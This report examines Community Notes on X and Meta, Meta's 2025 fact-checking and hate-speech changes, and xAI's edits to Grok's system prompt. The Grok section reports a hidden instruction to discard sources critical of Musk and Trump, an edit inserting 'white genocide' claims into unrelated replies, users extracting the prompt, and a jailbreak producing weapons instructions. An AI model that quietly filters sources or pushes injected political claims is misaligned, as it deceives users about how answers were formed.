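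That gap doesn't prove that X should have published the remaining notes. Some may be less helpful, and a note that divides people by their trust in institutions has arguably not won broad agreement. But the algorithm cannot distinguish such a note from a mediocre one, because it records both as having little appeal. This weakness matters most for subjects such as vaccines, where trust in institutions is a large part of the dispute.

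Small groups of raters may also be able to distort the results by coordinating. Simulations suggest that a determined minority could keep helpful notes from appearing, and the high threshold that protects against bad notes makes this easier.

Community Notes also provides some evidence on whether the earlier system was biased. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers favour one side. Chuai and colleagues note that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has rated Republican statements false about three times as often as Democratic ones. But they also cite research showing that Community Notes contributors flag posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats, so the imbalance doesn't depend on professional fact-checkers choosing what to check. It may reflect a real difference in what the two sides post or who volunteers to write notes,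 and Chuai and colleagues regard the question as open. They also found that notes on posts by left-leaning authors were more likely to disappear after publication.

### Meta's version

Meta launched its own Community Notes in the United States in March 2025. Most public information about its design comes from *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), an opinion by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. Meta told the Board that it had built the system on X's open-source algorithm and, like X, infers contributors' viewpoints only from their past ratings. It would not give an exact threshold, saying that the algorithm was too complex for a single number. Contributors must be adults with an account more than six months old, and every note must include a link to a source. Contributors may use AI to help write a note, but Meta doesn't plan to accept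 AI accounts as authors.

A note on Facebook, Instagram or Threads does not affect a post's reach, whereas Meta could demote a post that fact-checkers had rated false. Notes can also go on opinions and politicians' posts, which the fact-checking programme exempted. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that notes appeared on politicians' posts during the 2026 midterm elections, although some were not factual corrections.

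The most widely cited figure on Meta's system is that it publishes only 6% of proposed notes. Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, gave that figure in an update in September 2025. By then 70,000 contributors had written more than 15,000 notes, and Indicator calculated that Meta had published about 900 of them across three social networks. X published 8.7% of its notes in the same six months. The Oversight Board repeated the 6% figure in March 2026, and Laprevotte repeated it in November. By November it was more than a year old, and it covered only the system's first months.

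Meta's newer figures don't show what share of proposed notes it now publishes. In September 2026 the company reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, takes the 50,000 to be published notes, which would be a large increase on the earlier figure of 900. But Meta did not say how many notes people had proposed. The number of people who saw a note is also a poor measure of how many false posts went without one. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, tested coverage more directly and found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. That is a small sample of misinformation, and professional fact-checkers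 never reviewed most of the posts in their queue either, but the result suggests that many false posts go without a note.

Meta had asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expands Community Notes abroad. It did not ask whether notes work better than fact-checking, and the Board did not rule on that. Meta gave the Board only some general figures in confidence, so the Board relied mainly on research about X. In one example, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts at the height of the 2024 riots that followed an attack in Southport, England, and only one of those posts received a note.

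The Board advised Meta to keep Community Notes out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict. It also advised leaving out, at least initially, countries with repressive governments, a history of organised disinformation or poor internet access. It urged "extreme caution" in countries divided along several lines at once, where two large groups that usually disagree might share a prejudice against a minority. The algorithm could then treat their joint approval of a hostile note as a sign of quality. The Board asked Meta to report every six months during the initial expansion on how it was applying these criteria.

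In an update of 5 June 2026 to *Community Notes PAO*, the page with its reply, Meta marked this recommendation as "implementing in part". Meta said it would consider the Board's criteria, might use a risk matrix to choose countries, and would discuss the form of its reports with the Board. It did not commit to the six-month schedule or to excluding any type of country. Three months later it began testing notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company was suggesting its work with fact-checkers there could end.

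### What users decide and what the owner keeps

Community Notes lets users decide which posts to annotate, and their ratings determine which notes appear. On X, outsiders can largely check this, because X publishes the algorithm's code and the data behind it. When Andreou and Sirivianos ran their own version of the core model, its scores almost perfectly separated the notes X had published from those it had rejected. If the company secretly promoted notes its owner liked, researchers would have a good chance of noticing. At the time of the Board's opinion, Meta said it planned to publish similar data but had not yet done so.

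The owner still decides how ratings determine which notes are published, and those decisions affect how users behave. After Twitter switched to the bridging algorithm, Bertani and colleagues found that contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps, although they rated one another's notes more negatively overall. In September 2022 Twitter began to base people's right to write notes on how well their past ratings and notes had matched the algorithm's results. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that raters with minority viewpoints then moved towards the majority, and they suspect that these raters were protecting their standing. Both studies compare periods before and after a change, so neither can fully rule out other causes. But if they are right, the company's own rules encouraged some of the agreement that the algorithm detects.

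X's management also decided to raise some rating thresholds, add new scoring models and admit AI writers. Meta checks every note against its Community Standards and can block a note that users have approved. It describes notes as "separate from, and not a replacement for" its content moderation. At both companies, management alone still decides what counts as hateful conduct, which violations the software searches for and which accounts to suspend or restore.

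## Meta in January 2025: the end of US fact-checking and the new hateful-conduct rules

On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosening its hate speech rules worldwide, and no longer searching automatically for many less serious violations. Meta said it made all three changes because its moderation had "gone too far", Singman (2025) reported for Fox News. That reason explains the change in automated searching well, but it explains the new hate speech rules much less well.

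### How fact-checking worked and where it continues

Meta started its fact-checking programme on Facebook in 2016 and extended it to Instagram in 2019. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces broad changes to fact-checking, content moderation policies* (2025), more than 90 outside organisations took part, reviewing posts in over 60 languages. Fact-checkers investigated posts and rated them false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire or true, according to Meta's filings under the European Union's disinformation code. Meta then labelled posts with poor ratings, showed false ones to fewer people and refused to run them as advertisements. The fact-checkers could not remove posts or limit their reach themselves.

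For a time, Meta also demoted suspicious posts while they waited for a rating. It demoted the 2020 story about Hunter Biden for a few hours, and this became a lasting Republican grievance. Zuckerberg later promised that Meta would demote posts only after fact-checkers had rated them false. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* calls this promise the first step towards dropping the whole system, because it gave hoaxes time to spread. By January 2025, Meta had already given up the practice behind one of the best-known complaints about the programme.

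Meta said it was ending the programme because fact-checkers had biases of their own and checked too much, PBS reported. Bias is hard to test because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine. PolitiFact has rated more Republican statements false, and Community Notes shows a similar pattern, but neither result settles whether fact-checkers are biased. A 2024 study of Twitter users by Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues found that Trump supporters shared more links to low-quality news sites than Biden supporters did, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites instead of professional fact-checkers. A higher count of false Republican statements is therefore weak evidence of bias, though individual ratings may still have been unfair.

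The labels themselves seem to work, though less well on people who distrust fact-checkers. Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with about 14,000 participants and found that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were about 13% and 17%. These experiments measured the effect of a label on people who see it, but most false posts on Facebook never got one.

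Only users in the United States lost the programme. AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Meta's fact-checking still covered more than 100 countries. AFP is one of the paid fact-checkers and was working for Meta in 26 languages, including in Asia, Latin America and the European Union. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) shows that it was still using fact-checkers' ratings against misinformation in Europe in the second half of 2025. The contracts abroad may not last, given Meta's trial of Community Notes in Latin America.

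### What the new rules allow

The new hate speech rules apply worldwide. Meta renamed the policy "hateful conduct" and published the edits, so anyone can compare the two versions on its *Hateful Conduct* policy page. These are the main differences.

| Subject | Before 7 January 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the policy | Hate speech creates intimidation and exclusion, and "in some cases may promote offline violence" | Sentence deleted |
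| Calling a group mentally ill | Banned | Banned, except for "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" |
| Comparing people to objects | Banned, with women as property, transgender people as "it" and Black people as farm equipment among the examples | Only the comparison of Black people to farm equipment is still listed |
| Denying that a group exists | Banned | No specific rule |
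| Writing "I hate" or "I despise" about a group | Banned | No longer listed |
| Excluding a group from jobs | Banned | Banned, but users may argue for limits by sex in the military, policing and teaching, and by sexual orientation on religious grounds |
| Excluding people from spaces by sex or gender | Allowed only for health and support groups | Also allowed for toilets, sports and certain schools |
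| Blaming a group for spreading the coronavirus | Banned | No specific rule |

Much of the old policy remained in place. Users still may not attack people with slurs, compare ethnic or religious groups to animals or germs, deny the Holocaust, or call a whole group terrorists or paedophiles. Meta even extended one ban, on denying people political rights, to cover calls for imprisoning a group.

Deleting the sentence about violence changed less than the other edits did, although critics focused on it. The sentence explained the policy and did not ban anything, and the new text still describes certain stereotypes as "often linked with offline violence".

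Meta's new rules give migrants less protection from some insults. Meta sorts hateful posts into two tiers by severity, and only the upper tier protects people based on immigration status. The old upper tier banned calling a group thieves or filth. The new policy puts "basic criminality" and "dirtiness" in the lower tier, so a user can now apparently call immigrants in general thieves, but not murderers. Nationality is still protected in both tiers, so the same insult aimed at Mexicans would break the rules.

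The exception for allegations of mental illness is the best test of whether the new text is politically neutral. Meta justifies it by pointing to political and religious debate about "transgenderism and homosexuality". There is a reasonable argument for allowing more speech on these subjects, since legislatures and churches do debate them, and a platform that bans too much of one side's case has taken a position. That argument is convincing for the new permission to debate who may use which toilets or join the army, but weaker for insults. People also argue fiercely about religion, but users still may not call members of a religion mentally ill.

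The Oversight Board raised a similar concern. According to GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, the Board told Meta to frame its rules neutrally and replace "transgenderism" with a phrase such as "discourse about gender identity". Meta answered that it would "consider ways to update the terminology". In November 2026 the policy still contained both "transgenderism" and the exception.

In a video quoted in PolitiFact's *New Meta policy lets users call LGBTQ+ people ‘mentally ill’*, Zuckerberg described the old restrictions as "out of touch with mainstream discourse" rather than badly enforced, and named immigration and gender as examples. Mainstream opinion shifts with politics, so by this reasoning Meta could rewrite the same rules again after another election.

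### From searching to waiting for reports

Meta's third change was to limit its automated searches to illegal and very severe material. For less severe violations, it relies more on users to report a post before it acts, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes until they could be improved, and it required more certainty before removing a post. In some cases, several reviews must now reach the same decision. Meta said it would keep proactively hiding bullying and other harmful material from teenagers.

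The posts the software is least certain about include most of its mistakes, but they also include real violations. With a higher threshold, Meta therefore removes fewer harmless posts by mistake but leaves up more violations. User reports can catch only some of these, because if everyone in a group agrees with a hateful post, they may never report it.

Meta's reduction in automated searching probably extended beyond the United States. Its early claims about fewer mistakes covered only the United States, but it also reported fewer removals "across a range of policy areas" in its worldwide statistics.

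### Error rates, Trump and timing

To justify the changes, Meta said it had been removing millions of posts every day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. That error rate is a good reason to restrict unreliable software, but it does not justify changing what the rules prohibit, because a moderator who removed a post calling gay people mentally ill in 2024 was applying the rule correctly. The error rate also has little to do with fact-checking, which led to labels and demotion rather than removal.

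The timing suggests a political motive. In *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, Isaac and Schleifer (2025) reported that Zuckerberg and other executives had moved quickly since the election to repair relations with conservatives. During the campaign, Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if he did anything illegal to influence the vote. On the day of the announcement, a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, and he said "probably".

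Trump had no inside knowledge of Meta's decision and had good reason to take credit for it, so his answer shows little about Zuckerberg's motives. Meta's own conduct is better evidence. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, explained the changes on *Fox & Friends*, a morning programme with a largely conservative audience, and Zuckerberg singled out subjects on which Trump had just campaigned.

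But Meta had begun moving toward looser rules before Trump won. Zuckerberg sent his letter about pressure from the Biden administration in August 2024, and the promise to stop demoting unrated posts came in the same period. This could mean that he had long wanted looser rules, or that he was preparing for a possible Republican victory. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* cites both fear of Trump's retribution and frustration with high error rates. Each motive seems to explain a different part of the package. The error rates account for the restrictions on moderation software, while politics accounts better for which rules Meta rewrote and when. Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout, whereas Twitter had a new owner, and the obvious change in Meta's case was in who governed the country.

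### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals

Meta reported that, after the enforcement change, its mistakes in the US fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. Users also appealed less often, and Meta restored fewer posts.

However, Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell in the first quarter of 2025 to their lowest level since 2018. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports researchers' tally of Meta's data, apparently covering threats, hateful conduct and bullying. Meta's software removed 35 million such posts in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after, a fall of 51%. User reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

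SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that the drop in mistakes is partly a by-product of looking for fewer violations. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it then removes only 500 posts with the same software, about 75 will be removed wrongly. The number of mistakes has halved, but each removal is just as likely to be a mistake as before. A drop in mistakes therefore does not prove that Meta's judgment improved. Users are still better off in one respect, since in this example 75 fewer people lose a legitimate post.

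Enforcement precision is the better measure for that question. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines it as the share of enforcement actions that were taken against posts that broke the rules. Reviewers estimate it by checking a sample of the posts Meta has acted on. Two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. The published figures cover Facebook and Instagram worldwide.

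| Period | Facebook | Instagram | Mistakes per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (Meta's rough estimate) | 80–90% | 80–90% | 10–20 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% | Fewer than 10 and 13 |
| End of the first half of 2026 | About 91% | About 92% | About 9 and 8 |

The first row converts Meta's "one to two out of every 10" into the same terms as the other rows. Meta did not break that figure down between its two platforms. The third-quarter figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and the latest ones from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

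Meta has more than halved its error rate if the true rate in December 2024 was 20%, but precision has barely changed in eighteen months if it was 10%. The December estimate is too vague to show which is right. The two measures may also cover different things, because Meta excluded large spam attacks from the December estimate but does not mention that exclusion in its definition of precision. By Meta's own count, about one removal in eleven or twelve is still wrong, which is not far from the rate it described as a serious problem.

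Readers can also learn little about hate speech from the overall figure. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025. With precision above 90%, that implies more than 365 million removals in three months. The researchers' tally of 17.2 million automatic removals covers six months, so threats, hate and bullying probably make up only a few per cent of the total. Meta could become much better or worse at judging political speech without noticeably changing the average. Meta also does not break down its mistakes by users' politics, so nobody outside the company can check whether conservatives suffered more of them before the change or have benefited more from it.

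### A small rise that kept growing

Prevalence is Meta's estimate of how much prohibited material people see. In the first quarter of 2025, it stayed about the same for most types of violation, including hateful conduct. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a burst of bullying posts in March. Violent and graphic material also rose. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta nevertheless presented the results as a victory.

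Each of Meta's later reports described prevalence as consistent in most areas, with violent and graphic material always among the few exceptions. Taken together, the reports show a large increase in the prevalence of that material on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such material, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
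| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in eighteen months. Meta attributed a further rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, so the looser enforcement explains part of the increase. The fall at the end of 2025 also suggests that enforcement affects the share, because it followed an adjustment to automated detection. But the new training changed how reviewers labelled posts, so the figures before and after it are hard to compare. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards, which is a second change in how the figures are produced.

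### Threats against members of Congress

The best-known outside evidence comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had predicted abuse would surge. Its June 2026 study, "Safety Off", tested that prediction. According to Wired's report on the study, *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, CCDH collected nearly 8 million comments from the six months before and after the change, on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. An AI system then picked out the comments likely to break Meta's current rules.

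Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that the abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000. Total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the table includes rates calculated from those totals.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Increase in number | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
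| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 71 | 71 |

After the change, a comment was about 1.7 times as likely to contain a threat or hate speech, and no more likely to contain bullying. More than half of the widely reported fourfold increase therefore comes from people posting more comments. The raw number still matters to a member of Congress, because 7,600 threats are more frightening than 1,800 even if the total number of comments also rose. Meta also bears some responsibility for the extra comments, since it had stopped limiting political posts and begun recommending them more. But that was a separate decision from relaxing moderation, and the fourfold figure combines the effects of both.

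The classifier is another source of doubt. Ynetnews reports that the researchers used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, and that people checked the results and found them about 79% accurate. This probably means that 79% of a checked sample of flagged comments were real violations. It can't plausibly be the accuracy across all of the nearly 8 million comments, because that would imply about 1.6 million errors, and the system flagged only about 100,000 comments. If 79% of the flagged comments were real violations, the true number of threats would be nearer 1,400 before and 6,000 after, with the same ratio between them.

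The ratio would be wrong only if the classifier's accuracy differed between the two periods. A single accuracy figure cannot rule that out. It also doesn't show whether the classifier recognised threats, hate and bullying equally well, or how many abusive comments it missed.

How the researchers gathered the comments may matter more. Unless they saved comments as people posted them, they could count only those still online. In that case, the study is a reasonable measure of how much abuse Meta leaves up but a poor measure of how much people write. It could also exaggerate the rise, because Meta and the members' own staff had more time to delete the older comments.

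The study has no comparison group either, and political events could have raised the number of threats in both periods. The six months before the change included a presidential election, which should have raised it. The six months after covered the turbulent start of Trump's second term. Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* reports that the same group found a fivefold jump in threats and wishes of harm against candidates on X before the November 2026 midterms. X had made its main rule changes more than three years earlier, so an election alone may be enough to produce a large rise.

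Even with these problems, weaker enforcement probably contributed to the increase. Both the number and the rate of threats and hate rose during the same months that Meta's automatic removals halved. The researchers also judged both periods by the same rules, so a change of definition cannot explain the increase. Many of the comments quoted in the study disappeared from Facebook hours before its publication, after Wired had sent Meta a list of them. If Meta deleted them, it evidently agreed that they broke its rules but had not acted sooner.

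Politicians from both parties received abuse under Meta's looser enforcement. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who has since left Congress, received more abusive comments than anyone else in the study. Threats against Trump rose from 800 to 1,900, growing slightly more slowly than comments overall. The new exceptions in Meta's rewritten rules, however, mostly permit attacks and arguments that conservatives had wanted to make.

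### What stable prevalence can show

Meta told AFP that it could not address the study's claims because it had not received the report before publication. It added that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". The reply does not cover violent threats, which were the study's main finding and which Meta counts under a different policy. Even for hate speech, both results could be true, because prevalence covers everything people view on the platform, and comments under the posts of 100 politicians are a tiny part of that.

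The narrower definition of hateful conduct further weakens the reply, because a stable prevalence figure under a narrower rule is not evidence that people see the same amount of hostility as before. Prevalence counts only views of posts that break Meta's current rules. Suppose hateful posts drew 4 in every 10,000 views under the old rules, and Meta then permitted posts that accounted for a quarter of those views. If people went on posting and reading as before, prevalence would fall to 3 in 10,000. If Meta still reported 4, views of the posts that remained banned would have risen by a third. These numbers are invented, and the newly permitted posts may draw too few views to change the rounded figure.

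No published measure fills this gap. When someone calls gay people mentally ill on Facebook and Meta leaves the post up, the post no longer counts toward prevalence. If a moderator removes it out of habit, Meta's reviewers should now count the removal as a mistake.

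## Grok's design and the prompt changes of early 2025

Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, so Grok is the closest parallel in AI to the platform cases. But Musk loosened rules that Twitter already had when he bought it, whereas xAI built Grok around his complaints from the beginning. Grok still often contradicted him, and twice in early 2025 someone edited its system prompt in a way that protected Musk or echoed his views. xAI disowned both edits and quickly reversed them.

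### An alternative to "woke" chatbots

Musk has repeatedly accused other AI companies of letting "woke" political correctness corrupt their models, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. In his view, this bias keeps the models from finding and telling the truth, and could be "deadly". He wanted xAI to have "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not".

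xAI's launch statement, *Announcing Grok* (3 November 2023), put these ideas more mildly. xAI promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected, and that its tools would be useful to people of all political views. At first only a limited number of users in the United States had access. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, had an "Unhinged Mode" designed to give offensive answers.

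Seeking the truth soon conflicted with pleasing people of all political views. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who studies AI bias, had found that ChatGPT's answers to political questions leaned moderately left and socially libertarian. He then gave Grok some of the same tests and got broadly similar results, The Spokesman-Review reported. He suggested that the two companies had probably trained their models on similar text from the internet. When a chart of one result spread on X in December 2023, Musk replied that it "exaggerates the situation", and Rozado agreed that some other tests had placed Grok less far to the left. But Musk also promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

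That promise was to make Grok neutral, which is different from making it accurate. An accurate model's answers will sometimes favour the left or the right, and a model that scores in the middle of a political questionnaire can still get some things wrong. Musk may well have been right that the training text tilted Grok's answers, but the test he was reacting to measured opinions, so it couldn't show whether a shift would make Grok more accurate.

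Grok is also part of X, where it draws on posts in real time and users can tag @grok under a post to ask "is this accurate?". It often replies in a public post of under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). By May 2025, people had spent months asking it to settle their arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok therefore does some of the same work as Community Notes, but xAI can change Grok's verdicts by editing a few lines of text, without needing raters to agree.

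### What xAI told its trainers

xAI employs people it calls AI tutors to assess and improve Grok's answers during fine-tuning. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, summarises an investigation by Business Insider into the instructions these tutors received. The onboarding documents said that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". They also warned against answers that credit both sides of a debate when only one side has merit.

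Any developer might adopt those two rules. But the documents also told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Built In, citing the same outlet, says tutors also had to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. Neither summary mentions a matching list of right-wing faults, though the full documents may contain one. If they don't, the checking would push Grok to the right even if every correction were fair, because tutors would correct fewer of the errors that favoured the right.

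By early 2025 this training had not made Grok agree with Musk. Platformer found that it often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) describes conversations in which Grok 3 called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation and named Trump as a threat to American democracy. Users chose which screenshots to share, and Grok defended both men in other conversations, so these examples don't show how it leaned on average. Still, they suggest that fine-tuning is a slow and imprecise way to change a model's politics.

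### February 2025: sources that criticised Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in the week of 17 February 2025. Within days, users had got it to name Trump and Musk as people who deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led xAI's engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and the company added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on the subject. xAI's staff discussed that edit openly and stood by it.

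On 23 February a user posting as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of another instruction, VentureBeat reported. The instruction, as quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Walls's post, which Latin Times reproduced, placed it in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. Grok would therefore search the web, discard such sources and answer from the rest. A reader who saw only the answer could easily have thought that Grok had weighed the sources honestly.

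According to Czopek, users discovered the instruction when they asked Grok to show its "thought process" on who spreads the most misinformation and it appeared in the reply. Babuschkin confirmed the wording the same day and said that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. Grok 3 was so new that the instruction had probably been in place for a few days at most.

Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the employee had thought the change would help and had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, replied, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" The Decoder gives a slightly different account, in which xAI reviewed the prompt before a larger update but missed the line. The two accounts could both be true, which would mean that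 xAI's review failed to catch an instruction naming the company's own owner.

xAI's defence was that openness had worked. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," Babuschkin wrote, because users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok. He has a point, since outsiders found the instruction within days, and they might never have found it at a company that guarded its prompt well. But The Decoder points out that the same prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin explained that this was only to keep Grok from including it in answers by accident. Even if so, discovery depended on users who were good at extracting prompts, because xAI's own review had failed.

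Critics also objected that Grok had few restrictions overall but, for a short time, a special one that shielded Grok's owner and the president. In the same week, Linus Ekenstam, a technology entrepreneur, said that Grok 3 had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons, according to VentureBeat. xAI then added safeguards, which he could still partly get around. The shielding instruction would be expected if xAI's looser rules imposed a new bias, but xAI disavowed and quickly reversed it, which is evidence against treating it as company policy.

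A later change attracted less attention. On 13 April The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump when asked who spreads the most misinformation on X. Its answers now stated that the largest source was hard to identify, and that "misinformation" might just mean disagreement with a "mainstream narrative". The Decoder suspected a deliberate change because Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave the same kind of answer to rephrased versions of the question. The suspicion is reasonable, but the more cautious answer is also easier to defend, since there is no agreed way to rank spreaders of misinformation. If xAI did change Grok on purpose, it got much the same result as the February edit without leaving a crude instruction for users to find.

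### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated answers

In the second incident, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white people there, especially farmers, are victims of organised racial killing. A South African court called the claim "imagined" in 2025, and police figures suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the motive is mostly theft. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has often promoted the claim. On 12 May, Trump announced that the first group of Afrikaners, a white minority, had arrived in the United States as refugees from what he called a genocide.

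xAI later dated the edit to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. It affected the prompt of the bot that replies to users on X. For several hours, people who tagged Grok about other subjects got a paragraph about South Africa, often after a short answer to their question. One user asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Another wanted a message from Pope Leo XIV explained in terms of the video game *Fortnite*. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?", and Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was "highly controversial".

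Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response (Newsday, 2025). A chatbot's answers normally vary, but these made nearly identical points whatever the question. She thought that person had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. This is plausible, because a carelessly worded instruction in a system prompt can affect answers on any subject. A more careful editor could have limited the response to questions about South Africa, and users might then have taken much longer to notice.

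The exact wording of the edit is uncertain. In *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, Grok told Nolan and Smith (2025) that xAI had directed it to accept white genocide as real. But chatbots often invent explanations of their own behaviour, and Platformer warned against trusting this one. The explanation also fits Grok's public replies badly. In the answer about HBO, Grok noted that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, and described itself as "skeptical of both narratives". Either the instruction was milder than Grok's account of it, or Grok only partly followed it.

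The replies stopped on Wednesday, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions until late on Thursday, when it announced that an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said this had "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". TechCentral quotes xAI as admitting that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes.

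So xAI had a review process by May, but at least one person had enough access to bypass it. The company did not explain how, although it had blamed an unapproved prompt change for the similar problem less than three months earlier. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not edit a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

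### What is known about Musk's part

Nobody has shown that Musk ordered either edit. Babuschkin explicitly denied it on the record for the February edit, writing that "Elon was not involved at any point", but he worked for Musk, so his word is not independent. In May, xAI named no one, and its statement did not directly say that an employee was responsible. Musk had not commented by the time Platformer published its account the next day.

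The evidence that Musk was behind the edit is circumstantial. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* reports that the day before the edit, Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road. The original post claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorated murdered farmers of every race. Gizmodo also cites a 2023 report that Musk demanded changes to Twitter's algorithm after a tweet by Joe Biden got more views than his own. The time of the edit rules out little, because it was the middle of the night in California but early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was travelling with Trump.

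This gives Musk a motive and suggests that he is willing to interfere with his products. But Gizmodo concedes that it has no proof, and that staff may have seen Grok correct their boss and tried to help him. That explanation would also fit February, when, according to Babuschkin, the employee thought the change "would help". xAI could probably settle the question for May, because it can date the edit to the minute and so presumably has a record of the account that made it.

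If Musk gave the order, the owner could override the company's own review. If an employee acted unasked, the owner's well-known opinions were enough to change what the chatbot told the public. Either case raises the concern of Paul Graham, a prominent technology investor, who wrote that it would be "really bad if widely used AIs got editorialized on the fly".

### The published prompts

xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub by Thursday 15 May. Anyone could now read the standing instructions that the company did endorse, and some of them were political too. The published text told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". At about the same time, Grok told a user that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI did not clarify whether this answer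 was connected to the unauthorised edit, according to The Decoder. The endorsed instruction could also have contributed to it, since historians are a mainstream authority. In July xAI went further and told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

xAI published much more of its system prompts than most rivals did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared the leading developers in November 2025. xAI was publishing prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the reply bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as the text it adds when outside developers use its models. Anthropic published the prompts for its own Claude apps. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems.

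Snoswell argues that every major chatbot carries its maker's values, and he credits Musk's public statements with at least making Grok's easy to trace. But he also finds Musk more deceptive than his competitors, because Musk claims objectivity for a system that xAI has adjusted to fit a point of view. That criticism seems fair for the instructions to tutors, which the public learned about from journalists. It is weaker for the prompts, since anyone can read the phrase "extremely skeptical" and judge how neutral it is.

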